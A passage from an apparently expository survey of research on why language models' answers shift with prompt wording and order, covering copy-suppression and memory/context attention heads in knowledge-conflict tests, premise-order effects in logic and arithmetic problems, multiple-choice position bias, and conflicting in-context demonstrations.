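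Other changes had weaker effects. Amplifying the same head raised true answers only from 43% to 50%. Amplifying a head in layer 19 that favours the false answer raised false answers by about 12 points but lowered true ones by about 20, so some answers named neither city. The layer-15 head mostly promotes geographical words. On CounterFact, a dataset that also covers companies, people and other subjects, the same settings reduced both true and false answers and produced more invalid ones.

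*Competition of Mechanisms* tested the smallest GPT-2 model on 10,000 CounterFact prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the false answer on 96% of them. Several attention heads in its later layers promoted that answer. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 together made up about 70% of the total contribution against it. Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

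The researchers also multiplied these two heads' attention weight on the false answer by five, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to about 50%. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the GPT-2 test in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* and, as a control, amplified random heads in the same layers by factors of up to 10. With random heads amplified, the model mostly kept giving the false answer, so the result depends on the choice of heads.

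### Heads that suppress copying

The two GPT-2 heads attend to the false answer in the prompt and lower its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, rather than recalling the fact. This can't be seen from the difference Δₕ alone, because lowering the logit for "Google" changes Δₕ in the same way as raising the logit for "Apple".

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already studied the layer-10 head on ordinary web text. In their example, earlier layers continue "All's fair in love and" with "love", a word already in the prompt. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which helps "war" to win. To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does and calculated

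share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head ablated)

D measures how far the model's output probabilities move from their normal values, using the KL divergence. The result was 76.9%.

Copy suppression also makes ablation harder to interpret, because removing the heads that copy a word changes how the suppressing heads behave. They have less to suppress, so they reduce the word's score by less, which partly makes up for the loss of the copying heads. In the John and Mary task described earlier, GPT-2's two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation.

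These heads suppress copying in general, whether the copied word is true or false. Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statements with true ones, so that the prompt named Apple as the developer of the iPhone. If the heads targeted only falsehoods, amplifying them should do no harm here. But GPT-2's share of true answers fell below 90% when they amplified the heads fivefold and below 70% when they amplified them tenfold. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at the higher factor, and its wrong answers were mostly words such as "the" and "also".

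The original test had another flaw. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the true answer, as in "Apple A5", the name of a chip. With tenfold amplification, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest. On 45% of the rest, it gave neither answer. Much of what looked like recall may therefore have been copying from the subject's name in the prompt. The problem is smaller for Pythia-6.9B, where 29% of prompts contained the answer. On the other prompts, amplification raised true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

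In GPT-2, then, the competition is largely between heads that promote copying from the prompt and heads that suppress it. When suppression wins, the answer depends on what else is available to the model, which may be the stored fact, a hint in the subject or an irrelevant word. This partly meets the definition of mechanism competition, because identifiable heads push the margin in opposite directions, but the heads that suppress copying do not support an answer of their own.

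Some feed-forward neurons, like some attention heads, restrain copying from the prompt. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) studied "entropy neurons", units in the last feed-forward layer that mainly affect how confident the model is. The study ablated 12 of them in Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. On prompts where the model had given neither the stored answer nor the false one, it switched to the false answer 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% after random ablations. Where it had given the stored answer, it switched only 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% after random ablations. These neurons therefore rarely determine whether the model gives the stored answer or the false one.

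### Heads that change sides

A stronger claim is that some heads always draw on memory and others on the prompt. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, called these memory heads and context heads and suggested that their roles may be mutually exclusive. To find these heads, they reran each prompt with the false city replaced by a special token. They then patched one head at a time from this run into the original, held the other heads fixed and measured the change in the balance between the two answers.

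Across eight models, pruning the heads that worked against the answer from memory raised average use of memory on the capitals dataset from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning the heads that worked against the answer from the prompt raised use of the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Pruning heads chosen on capitals also affected other kinds of fact, though unevenly. In GPT-2 XL, it raised use of memory from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% in a dataset about countries. Simply instructing this model to use its memory cut its use of memory on capitals from 59.2% to 12.5%.

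Two later findings count against the idea that heads have fixed roles. Campregher and colleagues divided the CounterFact prompts by topic and found that GPT-2's main heads varied in strength, but each consistently favoured either the true or the false answer. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads switched between the two. One head in layer 24 favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language. Its average Δₕ over all prompts was only 0.03, so a search based on averages would miss it.

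Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, changed the form of the false information instead. They tested Gemma-2b on capitals with either a single false sentence or a coherent passage that supported the false claim. They ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the prompt's answer after a single sentence, then removed the same heads after a passage. The table gives the change in the probability of each answer for the top four:

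| Head removed | Single sentence: prompt's answer | Single sentence: stored answer | Passage: prompt's answer | Passage: stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Removing the last two heads helped the prompt's answer after a single sentence but helped the stored answer after a passage. Li and colleagues call all four heads "context heads". Under Jin and colleagues' definition, the last two would be memory heads in the single-sentence case, because removing them helps the prompt's answer.

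A change in probability can shrink because an answer is already close to 0% or 100%, but this cannot explain a change of sign. The reversal shows that a head's role depends on its input, but it does not show that an ordinary paraphrase would reverse that role, because the passage is much longer than the sentence and adds apparent evidence.

Campregher and colleagues tested smaller changes by replacing the opening word "Redefine" with nine alternatives, including "Repeat", "Update" and "Pretend the following is true". The main GPT-2 heads changed somewhat in strength, but none switched between favoring the prompt and favoring stored knowledge. Some of these openings alter the meaning of the prompt, which makes the stability more impressive. Still, GPT-2 is a very small model, and its heads were also consistent across topics where some of Pythia's were not.

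### Why interventions can cancel out

Attention heads do not seem to make fixed contributions to one answer, since removing more of the unhelpful heads can help less. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one helped the stored answer, then removed them in combination. With a coherent false passage in the prompt, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03 with no heads removed, 0.12 without the top head, 0.24 without the top three, and only 0.14 without the top ten.

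They explain this with a small theoretical model, a transformer with two layers and one head in each. It has learned both to recall facts and to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The second head does both jobs. The copied answer wins if

e^(C₁) · C₃ > e^(C₂) · C₄

and the stored answer wins if the inequality is reversed. C₁ and C₂ are the head's attention scores for the token to copy and for the subject of the fact. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly the head turns each kind of attention into support for an answer. Suppose C₃ and C₄ are equal, C₁ is 2.1 and C₂ is 2.0. The model copies. If a change of wording lowered C₁ to 1.9, the model would recall the fact instead, although the same head would still produce the answer.

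Cancellation follows from how the two heads depend on each other. The first head marks each token with the one before it, and the second uses these marks to find the token to copy. Without the marks, the second head can't copy, but it can still recall. A researcher who tests the heads one at a time during a conflict would classify both as copying heads, but removing both would also destroy recall. Real models have many more heads and less tidy representations, so this example shows that one head can hold both mechanisms, but not how often this happens.

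Li and colleagues designed an intervention to avoid the problem. They choose heads that help under every type of conflict, record their outputs in a normal run, and add scaled copies of these outputs in a second run. The recorded outputs do not depend on changes to earlier heads. Averaged over six kinds of fact, Gemma's accuracy was as follows:

| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
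|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Pruning heads as in Jin and colleagues | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Li and colleagues, one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Li and colleagues, two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Four examples about capitals were enough to choose the heads, which then worked on other kinds of fact, such as the sports that athletes play. Some heads therefore have stable effects. But a head that ranks highly on one kind of prompt may hurt performance on another, so researchers have to look for stability across several kinds.

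Experiments with steering vectors suggest that copying is easier to produce than recall. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, averaged the residual streams for prompts with the false answer in an irrelevant sentence and subtracted the average for prompts with it in a relevant one. They added or subtracted multiples of this vector in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Subtracting 3 times the vector could make a model copy, while restoring recall required adding about 30 times the vector and worked only at the tokens of the false answer. The results were broadly similar whether the question came before or after the false statement. However, the instructions told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which may explain part of the asymmetry.

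### Small changes of wording, large changes in the answer

Copying through induction heads depends on repeated patterns, so it should weaken when the question no longer matches the wording of the false statement. Campregher and colleagues tested this on GPT-2. They wrote both the false statement and the sentence to complete in three forms. The plain form is "iPhone was developed by". The second splits this into "Consider iPhone. It was developed by", and the third begins with "Many people know" in place of "Consider". The table shows how many of 10,000 prompts led to the true answer, with no intervention:

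| Form of the false statement | Completing the plain form | Completing the "Consider" form | Completing the "Many people know" form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 412 | 603 | 749 |
| "Consider" | 2,186 | 45 | 259 |
| "Many people know" | 1,928 | 761 | 10 |

In every row and column, the true answer was least common where the two forms matched. Changing only the false statement from the plain form to the "Consider" form raised the share of true answers from 4.1% to 21.9%. This is good evidence for a link between competition and prompt sensitivity, because the claim stays the same and a known mechanism predicts the direction of the change. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also shown that the copying heads contributed less when the forms differed.

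Fouilhé and colleagues found far larger swings in newer models. They kept the false statement the same and compared five ways of asking for the capital:

- "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"
- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, favoured the stored answer on 0.0% of prompts with the first wording, 71.0% with the second and 95.0% with the last. This 95-point gap is the largest reported for any of the 31 models. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80 points. That figure seems to describe a narrower test of the same wordings on the Pythia models, where the share of copied answers varied by 80 points or more.

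The swing was smaller in older and smaller models. It ranged from 6.6 to 16.4 points in the GPT-2 family, and grew from 22.6 points in the smallest Pythia model to 89.8 in the largest. Qin and colleagues found the opposite trend with their measure of interactions, which became more stable as models grew. One likely reason for the smaller swing is that a small model with little stored knowledge has only one good source for its answer, the prompt, so a change of wording is less likely to make it switch sources.

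The second wording moved Qwen3-14B towards memory, which simple pattern-matching does not explain. This wording repeats the false statement almost exactly, so it should encourage copying more than the question-and-answer format does. Induction heads may explain the results in the GPT-2 table while something else dominates in larger models. The logit-lens analysis by Fouilhé and colleagues shows that the two answers separate mainly in the second half of the network, but they did not trace the swing to particular components.

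They compared the log probabilities of the two cities, which avoids the shared template effects that complicated Liu and Chu's regression. But this comparison cannot detect a third answer, and the prompts were plain text without the markers that chat models normally receive, so users of a Qwen3 chatbot might see smaller swings.

### When the wording tells the model which source to use

All five wordings are requests for the same fact, but none makes clear whether the model should accept the false statement. "Of course" might suggest that the answer is common knowledge, while "I learned that" might refer to the previous sentence. Some of the sensitivity may therefore come from reasonable inferences about an ambiguous request, just as "pick the first number" was a reasonable reading of the ambiguous lists.

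Explicit instructions remove the ambiguity about which source to use. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, showed five models a document with a false statement and told them either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. With the first instruction, all five gave the false answer on essentially every question. With the second, GPT-5.5 gave it 6.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. The two instructions mean different things, so these differences, from 29 to 94 points, are not prompt sensitivity. But the largest is about as large as the swing between a question and "Of course" in Qwen3-14B, though neither of those wordings names a source.

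Jeripity Venkata treats conflicts with an explicit instruction as one of three regimes, each with its own main influence on the answer. The document's coherence matters most when the model simply sees a document and a question, while how well the model knows the fact matters most when it has already committed to its own answer. Studies can seem to disagree because they tested different regimes.

The test of prior commitment used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. GPT-5.5 accepted the false statement 98.4% of the time when it saw the document alone, but 84.0% of the time when it had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. In the latter case, the rate was 94.6% for the most obscure subjects and 71.0% for the best known, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. This fits the margin account, since a well-known fact should have a larger lead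 for the false statement to overcome.

When a single-turn prompt only included a reminder of GPT-5.5's answer, the model accepted the false statement 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the structure of the conversation. But the wording also changed. In the two-turn version, the user said that a new source disagreed, which could have made the model more cautious.

### Filler, position and repetition

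Irrelevant text can determine whether a model follows the prompt or its stored knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells between the false statement and the question. Pythia-2.8B then favoured the false city on 93% of prompts, up from 29%. A coherent passage supporting the false claim also increased copying, in all 31 models. On these results alone, the irrelevant prose seems to act as a substitute for evidence.

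Other families did not follow the same pattern. The filler prose increased copying by 18.2 points in Qwen3-1.7B but reduced it by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B. In the Ministral-3 family, the effect ranged from an increase of 22.8 points to a decrease of 38.8. Each figure comes from 2,000 prompts, so these differences are not due to chance. Within a model, the filler moves many answers towards the same source, which is hard to explain if sensitivity comes only from unrelated near-ties. But a theory of competing mechanisms is incomplete if it cannot predict whether filler will increase or reduce copying in another model.

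The position of the false statement matters too. Pythia-2.8B favoured the false city 92.5% of the time when prose stood between the statement and the question, but only 40.7% of the time when the same prose came first and the statement stood right before the question. If models simply copied the most recent text, the opposite would be expected. The observed difference might occur if copy suppression fades with distance faster than copying does. Ablating the suppressing heads in both arrangements would test that idea.

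Repetition had a more consistent effect. Stating the false capital twice instead of once led every Pythia model to favour it on 85% to 97% of prompts.

Some copying depends little on the meaning of the prompt. When the researchers changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model still favoured "London" on 97% of prompts, compared with 96% without the "not". In the 12-billion-parameter model, the same change cut the figure from 51% to 9%. The small model is stable because it ignores a word that should change its answer, so low sensitivity isn't always a sign of understanding.

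### Prompts that contradict no stored fact

Experiments on knowledge conflicts are limited in what they can show about changes of format or order, because most of those changes involve no false statement. In the experiments, researchers choose facts that the model knows and put a specific alternative in the prompt, which deliberately creates a strong rival answer. If someone replaces a colon with a dash in an ordinary question, there may be no second organised source of answers, only a second answer that happens to be almost as likely as the first.

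The swings in conflict experiments are not a good guide to typical effect sizes either. In Romanou and colleagues' tests on ordinary multiple-choice questions, paraphrases lowered two commercial models' average scores by less than 6 points, compared with the 95-point swing in Qwen3-14B, though the models and measures differ.

The mechanisms themselves are more likely to carry over. Copy suppression operates on ordinary web text, and models can copy from any prompt that contains possible answers. A few-shot prompt for classifying reviews, for example, repeats the labels "positive" and "negative" in its solved examples. If the question's layout matches some examples better than others, copying could favour their labels. A format change that breaks the match would then shift the answer predictably. Copying explains less in a multiple-choice question, because the prompt contains every option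 and something else must make the model favour one.

Wording could also change the answer through lexical task heads, without any false statement in the prompt, but the evidence for a strengthened rival task comes from ambiguous examples. Knowledge conflicts are better evidence that two opposing sets of components exist than that everyday formatting shifts the balance between them. A direct test would change only the layout of few-shot prompts that contain no false information, and measure whether the copying and suppressing heads change in strength. Patching those heads, with random heads as a control, would then show whether they cause the change in answers.

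The findings apply most directly to systems that add search results or documents to a user's question. In ordinary use of these systems, the prompt can conflict with stored knowledge, for instance when that knowledge is out of date. Jin and colleagues tested 1,000 such questions with five retrieved passages each. Pruning a small number of heads increased the share of correct answers that models recovered from the passages by 6.2 points on average. In these systems, the phrasing of the question and the position of a document could affect whether the model uses the document.

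## Whether order effects are systematic

Reordering a prompt keeps the same words, so it is less likely than paraphrasing to change the meaning. Reordering is therefore a good way to test whether errors favor one rival answer, as mechanism competition predicts, or scatter, as diffuse instability predicts. If errors scatter, switching between two equally good orders should turn about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong.

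### Premises in the order of the proof

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) uses logic problems made of facts such as "Alice is duve" and rules such as "If duve, then dax". The model had to prove a conclusion and name the fact or rule behind each step. An answer counted as correct only if the whole proof was valid. The proofs needed 4 to 12 rules, and some versions of the problems added 5 or 10 rules that the proof did not use.

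They measured order with Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 when the rules appear in the order the proof uses them, −1 when they appear in exactly the reverse order, and near 0 when they are shuffled without regard to the proof. The table shows the share of correct proofs on problems that needed 12 rules and had no distracting ones.

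| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best with the proof order, and PaLM 2-L's accuracy fell by 30.5 points when the order was reversed. The two weaker models could drop further on easier problems, where changing the order could cut their accuracy from over 65% to below 25%. Distracting rules lowered accuracy further and widened the gaps between orders. The models differed in which of the other orders lowered their accuracy most. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved towards the reverse, while GPT-4-turbo did worst on the mildest shuffle.

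Proof order might suit a model that processes text from left to right. Suppose a prompt contains the statement that A is true, followed by three rules and then the question of whether D is true.

| Rule read | Proof order | Known so far | Reverse order | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | If A then B | A, B | If C then D | A |
| Second | If B then C | A, B, C | If B then C | A |
| Third | If C then D | A, B, C, D | If A then B | A, B |

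In proof order, the vectors at each rule can build on the previous rule's conclusion, so the model can have derived D by the time it reaches the question. In reverse order, the vectors at "If C then D" cannot encode that C is true, because that follows only from later text. Two steps therefore remain after the last rule, and the model has to do them in the layers that process the question's tokens or by writing them out. Longer proofs leave more steps.

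This cannot fully explain the logic results, because those prompts listed the rules before the facts. While reading the rules, a model could only link them into chains ("if A then B" and "if B then C" give "if A then C"). It could build a chain equally well from the other end when the list was reversed, which may be why GPT-4-turbo handled fully reversed rules better than mildly shuffled ones.

Chen and colleagues point instead to how models write the proof. Models tend to use the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule does not apply yet, they may invent the missing fact and continue. PaLM 2-L's errors fit this explanation well. The share of its answers that failed because of an invented fact rose from 8.5% with the rules in proof order to 30% with them reversed, while it wrongly called the conclusion unprovable in at most 2% of cases under any order. For GPT-3.5-turbo, by contrast,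 shuffling raised the share of wrong "unprovable" verdicts from 24.5% to about 55%, and invented facts hardly became more common until the order was fully reversed.

The same pattern appears in arithmetic. In a second test, the researchers reordered sentences in 220 school word problems without changing the answers. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The detail that he lost 10 bills on the way home appears only after these steps. Because the loss happened before the spending, Thomas has 40 bills, spends 20, triples the remaining $400 to $1,200 and ends up with 240 five-dollar bills. In the published wrong answer, the model follows the order of the sentences, subtracts the 10 lost bills at the end and gets 290.

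Accuracy on these problems fell by 7 to 16 points, depending on the model. This drop overstates the effect of an arbitrary reordering, because the researchers tried possible orders of each problem until one made a model fail. They could then use that order if it preserved the answer.

### What newer models do

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models on questions about queues of 4 to 1,024 people. Each prompt listed comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether the person at one end of the queue was in front of the person at the other. Reshuffling the comparisons and the list of names changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

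The original lists were already in random order, so the test compares one shuffle with another. It shows that average accuracy is steady from shuffle to shuffle, but it cannot show whether putting the premises in proof order still helps. Rewording the premises had a larger effect than reshuffling them. Changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" throughout lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

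Individual answers were much less stable than the averages. When the researchers reshuffled the comparisons and also reworded some of them, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original prompts and 72% on the altered ones. But out of about 1,800 pairs, 278 answers went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right. If each of those 592 changes was equally likely to go either way, the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 24, so the observed gap of 36 is compatible with chance, as we would expect from diffuse instability. Random sampling must also have contributed to the changes, since the GPT models ran at a temperature of 1.

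On the same benchmark, however, GPT-4.1 showed a clear bias toward "yes" when the relation was "left of" instead of "in front of". It answered "yes" to 78% of the original prompts, although "yes" was correct for only half.

Reasoning before answering removed most of the disagreement. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions of a problem 79.2% of the time without reasoning, 96.0% with low reasoning effort and 99.4% with high effort. On a separate set of queues with 2,048 people, agreement at high effort was only 67.0%. That set also used a different pattern of rewording, so queue length may not be the only reason for the lower agreement.

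Results on ordinary logic benchmarks are less encouraging. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models reason step by step about whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown given some premises. Reordering the premises changed 14.8% of the verdicts on average, ranging from 8.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 20% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for DeepSeek Reasoner, a model built for reasoning.

These figures count changes in both directions and include any that would have occurred if the same prompt had been run again. Other harmless edits changed about as many verdicts as reordering did. Reordering the premises and adding an irrelevant one each changed 14.8%, and stating one premise twice changed 15.9%. If order had a special role in these problems, reordering should have changed more verdicts than repeating a premise. The result looks more like general sensitivity to edits, although the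 premises started in no particular order, so reordering them could not have disrupted a proof order.

An orderly arrangement can even hurt performance. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that clause order affected reasoning models on every type of problem, but on one type they did better after the clauses were randomly shuffled. The suggested explanation is that the original order puts related implications next to each other, so they look like a chain worth following and the model settles on the wrong structure too early. Order still has a consistent effect here, but the effect depends on what the neighbouring clauses lead the model to do.

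In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) found that the models that were more accurate on reordered problems also separated the orders more in their hidden representations. Each problem gave mappings such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 among irrelevant ones, asked for G(F(3)), and appeared in 50 orders. Tao computed the average hidden vector for each order and compared the distances between these averages with the spread of different problems in the same order. Across 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy and this relative separation had rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three settings. The third correlation was no longer clear after an adjustment for model size.

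This counts against Liu and Chu's argument that a model needs to bring equivalent prompts close together to answer them alike. A model may need to keep track of where each rule is to find it. But the evidence is only a correlation across models, and Tao measured average accuracy over all orders, not how often the answers agreed.

Order also seems to matter far less once the intermediate results are written down. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) took finished chains of reasoning, shuffled their lines and had models extract the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, two large models lost no accuracy. This fits the three-rule example, where order matters because the model has yet to carry out the steps.

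### Orders that prevent mistakes

Proof order is not always the safer choice. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, generated 383 problems designed to provoke mistakes that people make. In a typical problem, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. About 60% of people conclude that Mary has an ace, but this does not follow, because Sally could have a king when only the second alternative is true.

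According to the psychological theory behind these problems, people keep a set of alternatives in mind and drop those that fit new information less well. When they read that Sally has a king, it matches the first alternative, so they drop the second. If they read about the king first, they have no alternatives to drop yet. The theory therefore predicts that reversing the premises will often prevent the mistake.

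Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises for 38 models and counted how many of these fallacies became correct answers. The share ranged from 20% to 88%, and was 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect was statistically significant at the 5% level for 27 of the 38 models.

This is good evidence that order effects can have a direction, because a theory from outside machine learning predicted it. But the percentages exaggerate its strength. They cover only answers that started out wrong, as in Yang and colleagues' test of amplified heads, so they do not measure the net effect.

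Other order effects vary in direction between models. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on inferences from general statements that allow exceptions, such as "Birds fly". Putting the specific premise ("Tweety is a bird") before the general one helped some models and hurt GPT-4 Turbo. An order effect can thus be consistent within one model but not hold for language models in general.

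### Where changed answers land

Multiple-choice questions make the direction of order effects easier to measure, because an evaluator can rotate the options and record which position the model picks. Among the older models in *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama models tended to pick the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to pick the last. With five options, Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices shifted towards the middle.

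A single bias score hides the distinction between directed and scattered changes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows how to separate them. Suppose a question has K options and the evaluator rotates them so that each appears once in every position. A model that always picks the same content will then pick every position equally often. Only the questions on which its choice changes with the order can tilt the totals. Let F be the share of such questions, g(r) the share of their answers that land on position r, and f(r) the share of all answers that do. Then

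f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K)

It follows that the standard deviation of f across positions, a common measure of bias, equals F times the standard deviation of g. Two quite different models can therefore get the same score. In the first, 20% of questions depend on the order, and the answers to them land on the first of four positions 70% of the time and on each of the others 10% of the time. In the second, 60% of questions depend on the order, but their answers land 40% on the first position and 20% on each of the others. Both models score 0.052. The first has a strong lean that affects few questions, which is closer to what competition predicts, and the second is mostly scatter. (The numbers are invented.)

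Options usually have letters, so a preference for the first position may be a preference for the letter "A". *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of models that check answers about videos, could not separate the two. It found that the strongest models had no preference for the first option, but that models tended to avoid the last option in 21 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark.

Two other studies separated the effects of position and label. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), models had to guess the answers to legal questions from the options alone, and their bias depended mainly on position and less on the labels. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 candidates, and their choices clustered near the start of the list even when the index numbers ran backwards.

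### Examples and items

Researchers have known for longer that the order of solved examples can be a problem. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that some orders of the same few examples brought a model close to the best results of the time, while others left it performing at chance. A good order for one model did not carry over to another, which made the effect look unpredictable.

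*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) found a clear pattern with much longer prompts. The researchers gave 15 models 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, and asked which of two labels applied to more of them. The correct label always applied to 1,100 items and the other to 900. They used only items that two reference models had classified correctly one at a time, so the difficulty lay in combining them. They arranged the same items in seven ways, for example with all the majority items first, in the middle or last.

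The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst arrangement was at least 40 points for every model and about 90 for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. It was larger than the variation from drawing a different set of items. Some gap would appear by chance, because the gap is between the best and worst of seven results. Each model had 30 trials on most arrangements (five tasks, two choices of majority label and three sets of items). If a model's true accuracy were 70% under all seven arrangements, the expected gap would still be roughly 20 points, well below the observed gaps.

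The effects also have a direction, with models generally doing best when the majority items came first and more than half doing worst when they came in the middle. The written reasoning of four models suggests why. Of the 222 traces that led to a valid but wrong answer, 72% mainly discussed consecutive items from the beginning of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. A model that judges by the first 200 items will be right if the majority comes first and wrong if it comes last or in the middle, because the list then opens with a block of minority items.

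The token budget may explain part of this, since 20,000 output tokens leave only 10 per item. But one model remained strongly sensitive to order with a budget of 100,000 tokens, and majority-first lists had an advantage even with only 100 items. Telling the models to consider every item did not reliably help.

These errors are highly systematic, but explaining them does not require two mechanisms. The model in effect draws a small, unrepresentative sample and then answers correctly for that sample.

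### One false example among several

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) looks most closely at order inside the network. In its main task, operator induction, the model sees solved arithmetic problems with an unknown operator and must infer what the operator is. An invented example is "2 ? 3 = 5; 6 ? 2 = 8; 4 ? 3 = 7; 3 ? 5 =", where the operator is addition and the answer is 8. The researchers then corrupted one of the solved problems by using a different operator. Here, the third might become "4 ? 3 = 12", which fits multiplication, and a model that adopted this rule would answer 15. In a second task, models learned made-up words for real concepts. Models can't do either task from stored knowledge.

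One study tested two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and moved a false example from position to position. The false example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy still fell when the other seven of eight examples were correct, and the size of the drop varied with the false example's position.

When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the false rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Random errors would follow it less often, but how much less depends on the number of alternatives. If the model chose among only three operators, random errors would match the false rule half the time.

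To see when the two rules appear inside the network, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a vector. With one false example in the prompt, the probes detected both the correct and the false operator, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The researchers also applied the logit lens to a changed prompt that required the model to name the operator. Neither operator had a noticeable probability until the late layers, where both probabilities rose together. In the last layer shown, the average probability was 0.39 for the correct operator and 0.22 for the false one, compared with 0.53 and 0 without corruption.

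Jiao and colleagues infer that the conflict arises in one stage and the model resolves it in another, and they looked for the attention heads behind each stage. The heads they call vulnerability heads are mostly in early and middle layers. They pay far more attention to some positions than to others, and their output changes a lot when the example at a favoured position is false. Susceptible heads are mostly in late layers, and their support for the correct operator over the false one drops the most when an example is corrupted. Ablating a few of these heads improved performance by over 10%. Masking the vulnerability heads also reduced the later heads' contribution to the false operator, which links the two stages.

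Accuracy is the right measure for such an intervention, because consistency alone can be misleading. When Jiang and Zhai ablated selected heads in Qwen3-8B, the model's answers became more consistent because they depended less on the task. The share of queue problems with the same answer to both versions rose from 81% to 93%, but accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59% on the original prompts and from 59.5% to 52% on the altered ones.

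The experiment by Jiao and colleagues comes closer than any other study of order to showing competing mechanisms, since it has two known rules, errors that follow one of them, and heads whose removal helps. But it is not a clean case of prompt sensitivity, because the false example changes the prompt's content as well as its arrangement, as did the ambiguous demonstrations behind the Bluesmobile answer. Comparing positions also changes more than the order, because corrupting the second example and corrupting the fifth give different sets of examples. A stricter version would move the same false example through the list.

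The vulnerability heads are also a problem for the competition view. Jiao and colleagues selected them partly for their uneven attention to positions, a bias that would exist without any false rule. Position may determine how much each example counts, and the false rule may matter only because it appears in an influential position.

### How position alone creates a bias

Transformers favour some positions for reasons unrelated to content. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) points out that feed-forward layers, normalisation and most other parts of the network process a vector the same way at every position. Position affects the output through two features of attention. The causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones, and the position encoding marks where tokens are, usually in a way that weakens attention over long distances.

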